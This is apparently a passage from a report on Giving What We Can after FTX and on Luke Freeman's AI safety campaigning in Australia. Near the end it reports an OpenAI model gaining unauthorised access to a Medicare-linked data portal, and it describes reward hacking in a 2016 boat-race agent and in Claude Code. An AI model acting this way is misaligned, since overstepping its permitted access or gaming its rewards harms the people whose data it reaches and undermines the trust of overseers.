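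Donors asked whether money they gave through GWWC was safe. Freeman replied in a public notice that both charities behind the platform were solvent, and would still be solvent without the money they had received from FTX. He said they would keep accepting donations and passing them on. He apologised for the delay and said legal duties prevented him from giving as much detail as he would like. One donor then asked whether donations would still reach the chosen charities if the bankruptcy estate reclaimed everything FTX had given.

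Freeman was answering for both halves of Effective Ventures (EV), which housed about a dozen projects. Zachary Robinson, who took over the American half in January 2023, later explained the silence in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024). He wrote that EV's lawyers had strongly advised against public statements, and that in the first two months everything staff said publicly about FTX needed central approval. EV struggled even to establish how much FTX money it had. Some of its projects had already spent grants that FTX had promised but not paid.

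Robinson described this as a financial crisis, while Freeman's notice was reassuring. Both could be right, because an organisation can be solvent and still be in serious trouble, and later events supported Freeman. In December 2023, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that the organisation had paid the estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The money had come either from FTX or from donors who knew about this use and supported it. This answered the donor's question a year late. The settlement did not take money that people had given for other charities.

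EV also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud. That finding doesn't settle whether people at EV should have been more suspicious. Two of EV's trustees, including MacAskill, had also held positions at the FTX Foundation, so they had roles at both the organization giving the grants and the one receiving them.

### Looking for more donors

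In November, a year after the collapse, Freeman (2023) appealed for support in *GWWC is funding constrained (and prefers broad-base support)*. GWWC needed $2.1 million for its basic budget and expected to start 2024 between $300,000 and $900,000 short. He had said in June that some funders had been nervous about EA and EV since FTX. GWWC also refused money from the evaluators and grantmakers whose recommendations it used, so that donors could trust its advice.

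A commenter asked whether this meant refusing money from Open Philanthropy. It did not, and Open Philanthropy was GWWC's largest funder. GWWC had also received some money from the Future Fund but had since returned it. Open Philanthropy would fund at most half the budget of an organisation like GWWC, and both sides wanted its share to fall. GWWC's policy removed the most direct conflict of interest, but one foundation could still cause a crisis by changing its mind about funding GWWC.

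Small donors gave far too little to replace it. In June 2023, Freeman had reported about $1,200 a month in regular small gifts towards GWWC's own costs, which is $14,400 a year, or 0.7% of the basic budget for 2024. His more promising idea was to let people add 10% for GWWC whenever they donated through its website. The site was likely to handle over $25 million in 2024, so if everyone agreed, GWWC would receive $2.5 million, enough to cover its basic budget. However, if gifts through the website were as uneven as GWWC's recorded donations, fewer than 1% of donors would supply about half of that money.

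### Leaving Effective Ventures

Giving What We Can announced in December 2023 that it would leave EV, on the same day EV said it would release all its projects. Freeman said in the announcement that GWWC had been considering this for some time. It wanted a board focused on its own mission, more control over costs, and the ability to manage its own legal and reputational risks. The last reason was especially good, because when one EV project took money that later caused legal trouble, all of them were exposed and everyone had to follow the lawyers' restrictions.

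The separation was complete by 31 August 2024, shortly before Freeman announced his departure. Giving What We Can had its own charities in the United States and the United Kingdom, with a Canadian one to follow. It could already process bank transfers and gifts of shares more quickly (Giving What We Can, 2024).

When Robinson published his account that October, Freeman replied that the restrictions on communication had harmed the community. But he thought EV's leaders had acted with integrity and made important improvements, including better financial controls and checks on donors. He added that such reforms are much easier to make before a crisis. Freeman had worked closely with these people and was grateful for their help, so he wasn't an impartial judge. Still, he had left GWWC by then and had less reason to protect EV, and he had said in 2023 that he cared more about good governance than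 many other EA leaders did.

### Many donors and many views

The collapse is strong evidence for having more large donors and for not spending money before it arrives. It is weaker evidence for relying on small donors, since GWWC tried this and raised very little. Having more donors would have made the loss of funding less damaging, but it wouldn't have prevented the fraud. According to Robinson, even EV's stricter checks would probably have missed the fraud, because finding it would have taken expert financial audits.

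The FTX collapse gives much less support to the case for a wider range of beliefs. A movement can have a concentrated donor base without having a narrow set of beliefs, and vice versa. Open Philanthropy was one foundation, yet it funded work on malaria, farm animals, criminal justice and AI. Ten thousand small donors could all believe that only AI matters. Bankman-Fried's customers would have lost their money even if all his donations had gone to bed nets.

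The FTX collapse did show the value of different kinds of experience. EV's boards had favoured people who knew philosophy and effective altruism, and after the collapse they looked harder for people who had run organisations. Freeman made a similar point in June 2023, saying that people with different backgrounds catch different mistakes. But this is a reason to recruit accountants and lawyers, who may hold the same views about AI risk as everyone else.

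The two problems overlap when a dominant donor's decisions determine which views have paid advocates. Wild Animal Initiative, which supports research on the welfare of wild animals, described a "pretty big shock" to its field when Good Ventures, Moskovitz's grantmaking foundation, decided to stop funding it. The decision meant that fewer people would be paid to argue for helping wild animals, even though the strength of the arguments hadn't changed.

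Money can also make people keep quiet. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, the forum member abrahamrowe (2026) recalled drafting a critical post about the congressional campaign of Carrick Flynn, who had ties to the movement. This was about six months before FTX fell, around the time of Freeman's post. The author felt that the influx of money was degrading the community's norms, but didn't publish the draft and later regretted that.

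Similar feelings had returned by 2026 because many staff at Anthropic, an AI company, know EA and intend to donate. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) had already compared the prospect of this money to the months before FTX fell. Many Anthropic employees would be a broader donor base than one billionaire, but their wealth would still depend on the value of a single company. They would also be funding work on AI risk with shares in a company that builds advanced AI, so an organisation that wanted to criticise Anthropic or slow it down might need other donors.

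## What has Freeman done for AI safety in Australia?

After Giving What We Can, Freeman went to work on one of the causes he had presented to donors. He joined Good Ancestors, a small charity that presses Australian governments to prepare for pandemics, AI disasters and other catastrophes. Around 2025, Good Ancestors told prospective donors that it put roughly 80% of its effort into AI safety. Recent grants had let it hire Freeman and Emily Grundy, a former AI governance researcher at MIT.

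Good Ancestors named Freeman as part of its team without giving a job title. His EA Forum profile doesn't list a current job either, so it is unclear what his position was or whether he still held it in late 2026. He also changed subject in his posts there. None of the five he published between his farewell to GWWC and the end of 2025 was about giving. One was about an AI safety election campaign, one about national security and three about jobs at a new government institute.

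The charity had changed its language by then. Good Ancestors Policy (2023) told a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry that it was dedicated to reducing existential risk and improving humanity's long-term future. A year later it described its aim as solving this century's most challenging problems. GWWC had made a similar change when it renamed its third cause area. The newer wording is easier to put to a minister, who can agree with it without accepting longtermism.

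### How Good Ancestors works

Good Ancestors looks for issues with high stakes, where it can contribute and where there is a "policy window", meaning conditions that make change possible. Its staff adapt existing research and proposals to Australia. They have also begun doing their own research, and the British government's AI institute has paid for work on new AI risks. They build public pressure through the media and through allies such as unions, church groups and animal advocates. They also brief ministers, advisers and officials in private, and reported a roughly tenfold increase in meetings with elected officials over 12 months.

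Greg Sadler, the chief executive, is the public face of this work. He spent 15 years in the Australian public service, partly on counter-terrorism and the COVID-19 response, and has testified to the Senate about AI.

The results are hard for an outsider to judge. Good Ancestors says the government has used its briefs in internal decisions, but that it can't share all of its evidence publicly. It is also encouraged by "echoes", when officials mention having heard similar ideas elsewhere. Its allies might have spread those ideas, but other groups might also have come up with them independently. A better sign is that Good Ancestors says it persuaded the government to change a fund's rules so that grants could go to work on global catastrophic risks, though this is a much smaller achievement than a new institute or law.

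### The calls for an institute before 2025

Good Ancestors coordinates Australians for AI Safety, a campaign group that gathers experts' signatures on open letters. The first letter, in 2023, went to Ed Husic, then the industry minister. Someone involved in it feared that, unless it changed course, Australia would be a sceptical voice in international negotiations and set back global agreements.

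The group says it has also called for an Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI) since 2023. An AISI is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. In August 2024, Australians for AI Safety (2024) published another letter calling for one. The signatories complained that Australia had not positioned itself to learn from or contribute to global efforts, and warned that people too often learn lessons "only after something goes wrong". Freeman was still running GWWC then, but he had already held a leadership role at Good Ancestors.

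Good Ancestors also made an economic case for an institute. In its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025), the charity told the Treasury that AI could be worth between $45 billion and $600 billion a year to Australia by 2030. It argued that people would adopt AI faster if an institute addressed their worries about safety. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is too wide to be much of a forecast. But the argument gave even a treasurer who wasn't concerned about human extinction a reason to fund an institute.

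### The 2025 election campaign

Freeman announced the group's federal election campaign on the EA Forum on 24 March 2025, about six weeks before the vote. The campaign called on the next government to establish an AISI and advance an Australian AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, meaning legal requirements for systems that could do serious harm.

The campaign combined an expert letter with a scorecard showing where the candidates in each electorate stood on the two demands. Voters could use the campaign's website to write to candidates who hadn't stated a position. Freeman asked supporters to sign the letter, email their candidates and share the campaign with contacts connected to Australia.

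He gave two reasons for acting then. The first was that AI might transform society within a few years. Sadler made the same case in *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, writing that this could realistically happen during the next term of government, though experts disagreed about the timing. The second was that forecasts gave about a 40% chance of a hung parliament, in which no party has a majority. Independents and small parties could then bargain over who governed, so a promise from one of them might matter a lot. The same forecasts implied a 60% chance that such promises would matter much less, but emails and a website cost little, so the attempt was still reasonable.

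The demands were modest compared with the danger. Freeman described them as fairly narrow and achievable, and as a complement to broader work on governing AI. Although an Australian institute can't stop an American company from building a dangerous model, it can test models, advise regulators and give Australia more influence over international rules. Toby Ord, who signed the letter, warned that Australia might otherwise have little say over systems that would increasingly affect its future.

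The campaign's sharpest claim was that Australia had committed in the 2024 Seoul Declaration to creating an AI safety institute and was the only signatory that had not done so. Sadler said that breaking a formal commitment would set a dangerous precedent. The campaign somewhat overstated what Australia had promised in the declaration. Its signatories supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant institutions, which is looser than a promise to build an institute. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), at the University of Technology Sydney, referred instead to a 2024 commitment to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A country that joins such a network can fairly be expected to have an institute, so the campaign was right to criticise Australia's delay, though it had a weaker case that Australia had broken a promise.

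### Scouts and soldiers

One commenter on Freeman's announcement suggested that, as AI risks became more concrete, effective altruists should spend less time "scouting" and more "soldiering". Scouts look for the truth about a problem and its possible solutions, while soldiers pick a solution and push it through "the messy real world of people and politics". The commenter thought the campaign showed how much a little soldiering could achieve. Another commenter agreed and linked to an argument by the activist Holly Elmore that scouts' work is worth nothing unless someone acts on it.

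Freeman didn't reply, but the exchange bears on his case for a big tent. In 2022 he wanted the movement to keep presenting itself as a question, whereas an election campaign has to present an answer, because candidates can't commit to open-minded inquiry. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because he had also favoured specialist efforts outside the EA brand, and Australians for AI Safety is one. An institute is also unusually safe to campaign for if you are unsure how dangerous AI is, since its job is to find out. An AI Act requires more confidence, because it imposes costs on companies before anyone knows whether the rules prevent harm.

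The danger of soldiering is that campaigners stop noticing weak arguments for their own side. The Seoul claim is a small example.

### One demand met, one refused

Labor won a large majority on 3 May 2025, so pledges from independents lost most of their value. The campaign now had to persuade the new industry minister, Tim Ayres, and the assistant minister, Andrew Charlton.

Experts sent the two ministers another letter. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*, the campaigners argued that an institute and an AI Act would build public trust in AI and so speed up its adoption. Good Ancestors added a white paper with further proposals, such as hosting the next international AI summit and revising Australia's voluntary safety standard.

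Ayres and Charlton announced the institute on 25 November 2025, eight months after Freeman launched the campaign. In *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Australians for AI Safety described the decision as a response to calls going back to 2023. The group also warned that the institute's success would depend on its leadership and a focused mission.

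The other demand went badly at first. The government's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, contained no AI Act. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes the alternative of updating existing laws and adding targeted ones where necessary. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech from July 2026, Charlton argued that this produces "faster rules" because the regulators already understand their sectors. That is a good argument for medical devices or workplace surveillance, but a weaker one for a general-purpose model that can both write malware and give medical advice, since no single regulator is responsible for it.

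### Recruiting for the institute

After the institute was announced, Good Ancestors tried to help it recruit good staff. In *Join the Founding Team*, Freeman, Grundy and colleagues (2025) encouraged Australian citizens to apply for jobs there as researchers, engineers, risk specialists and senior leaders. Advertised salaries ranged from $99,000 for a junior risk specialist to $200,000 for the head of research and testing.

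Their main argument was based on replaceability, the idea that someone who takes a job makes a difference only to the extent that they do it better than the person who would otherwise have been hired. Britain and the United States already had a fairly steady supply of AI safety researchers, while Australia had few, so the gap between the best candidate and the next was probably larger in Australia. Freeman and colleagues added that strong early staff attract others. They also thought Australia could set examples for other countries, as it had with plain packaging for tobacco.

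The replaceability argument is persuasive if the institute can use good people well. But even a brilliant researcher would achieve little there if the institute had little influence, and in December 2025 nobody could know how much it would have. Freeman and colleagues said they had no formal relationship with the institute and that readers should also consult the government's own information.

They told readers to apply even if they didn't meet every requirement and offered help with problems such as moving back to Australia or getting a security clearance. Freeman also advertised free information sessions. Australians for AI Safety gave Sadler 45 minutes to explain what the institute might do and how to write a public service application. Nobody has published how many applicants or hires came from these efforts.

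### What the institute does

Kate Conroy, a philosopher who also leads work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, started as the institute's first head in May 2026. She had previously worked on managing AI risks in the Queensland government and co-written a national framework for checking government AI systems, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute*. ABC News (2026) reported that the institute is part of the industry department and is not an independent regulator. It became operational on 2 June, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*.

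Charlton gave it three jobs: testing new models, helping regulators respond to new risks, and shaping international rules in Australia's interests. He said it was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. It had signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts to share methods and expertise. With the Gradient Institute, an Australian research group, it was studying what goes wrong when many AI agents interact, even if each one follows its own rules. It was also supporting a project led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend.

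To explain misalignment, Charlton described an AI that OpenAI researchers had trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. They rewarded it with points, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing the race. This is reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task. Freeman had written on Bluesky in March 2025 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was powerful but prone to reward hacking. His comment was about a current product and doesn't show how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

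Charlton also announced that Professor Paul Salmon would lead the institute's research on safety science. A Professor Paul Salmon from a centre for human factors research had signed the 2025 campaign letter, and he is very probably the same person. If so, the institute hired from the community that had lobbied for it, as one would expect in a country with few experts.

The main criticism of the institute is that it is too small. In *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) put its budget at A$29.4 million over four years, or about A$7.4 million a year. Singapore spends around A$11 million a year on its institute. Canada has allocated about A$50 million over five years, and Britain allocated around A$460 million in its 2025 spending review. OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, or the Australian institute's annual budget every two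 or three hours. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so the institute doesn't need to match OpenAI's spending. But Australia is spending less per year than Singapore, which has less than a quarter of its population.

Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, also wanted a digital duty of care, which would require online services to protect their users from foreseeable harm. The following week, ministers listed the duty among their AI safety priorities, alongside privacy reform and safety at work (Fraser, 2026).

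### Mandatory rules after all

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia, with a new regulator to enforce them. This moved the government towards the demand it had refused a year earlier. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. Those that don't comply could face significant penalties.

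The announcement followed a breach in June, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's report reached the government about three months later and went to a generic inbox, according to Chetan Arora, a software researcher quoted in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026). The government commissioned a review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, including one to consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour by their models.

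Arora called the plan a good first step but only half the job, because a report is made after the damage is done. He wanted companies to document what each AI agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. An agent that is refused access should stop and report back instead of looking for a way around the refusal. Geoff Webb, a professor at the same university, wanted the law to make developers and deployers clearly responsible for what their systems do.

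The plan also differs from the campaign's demand. It covers the companies that build the most advanced models, whereas rules for high-risk AI would usually also cover a hospital or employer using a less advanced system dangerously. The plan isn't law yet. ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* places the new rules in the government's planned AI standards legislation. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* had reported in July that this legislation was due in parliament in early 2027.

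### How much did the campaign cause?

Australia created an institute, as the campaign had asked, but this is weak evidence that the campaign caused it. Australia had already made international commitments in 2024, and the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan already had institutes. The government might well have created one anyway, perhaps later or with a smaller budget.

Still, Australia had gone a long time without acting on those commitments, and Good Ancestors kept raising them with the people who could act. Charlton's speech also made an economic case similar to the campaigners'. He said that a lack of trust was the greatest threat to Australia's success with AI, and that safety would make adoption possible. He may have taken this from Good Ancestors, but many governments and technology companies say the same. The campaign's most plausible effect was to bring the decision forward.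 If it did so by six months, that would amount to about A$3.7 million worth of the institute's work at its present budget.

The campaign has a weaker claim to credit for the November rules. White described them in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* as the government's response to the Medicare breach. The breach can't be the whole explanation, because Albanese had announced an Office of AI and new standards in July, before the government learned of it. But by then other groups were also pressing the government. The Minderoo Foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* describes a meeting of AI experts in May 2026 that the deputy prime minister and both industry ministers attended. Good Ancestors tries to have proposals ready for when the government has reason to act. The breach gave it one, but whether officials used Good Ancestors' proposals is not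 public.

Freeman's own contribution is even harder to isolate. He announced the election campaign and helped write the recruitment post, but Sadler had been calling for an institute since 2023 and did much of the talking to ministers and the media. Researchers at GWWC could count pledges and estimate how much money each one brought in, but Good Ancestors' donors have no comparable figure, and much of the evidence that might reassure them is confidential.
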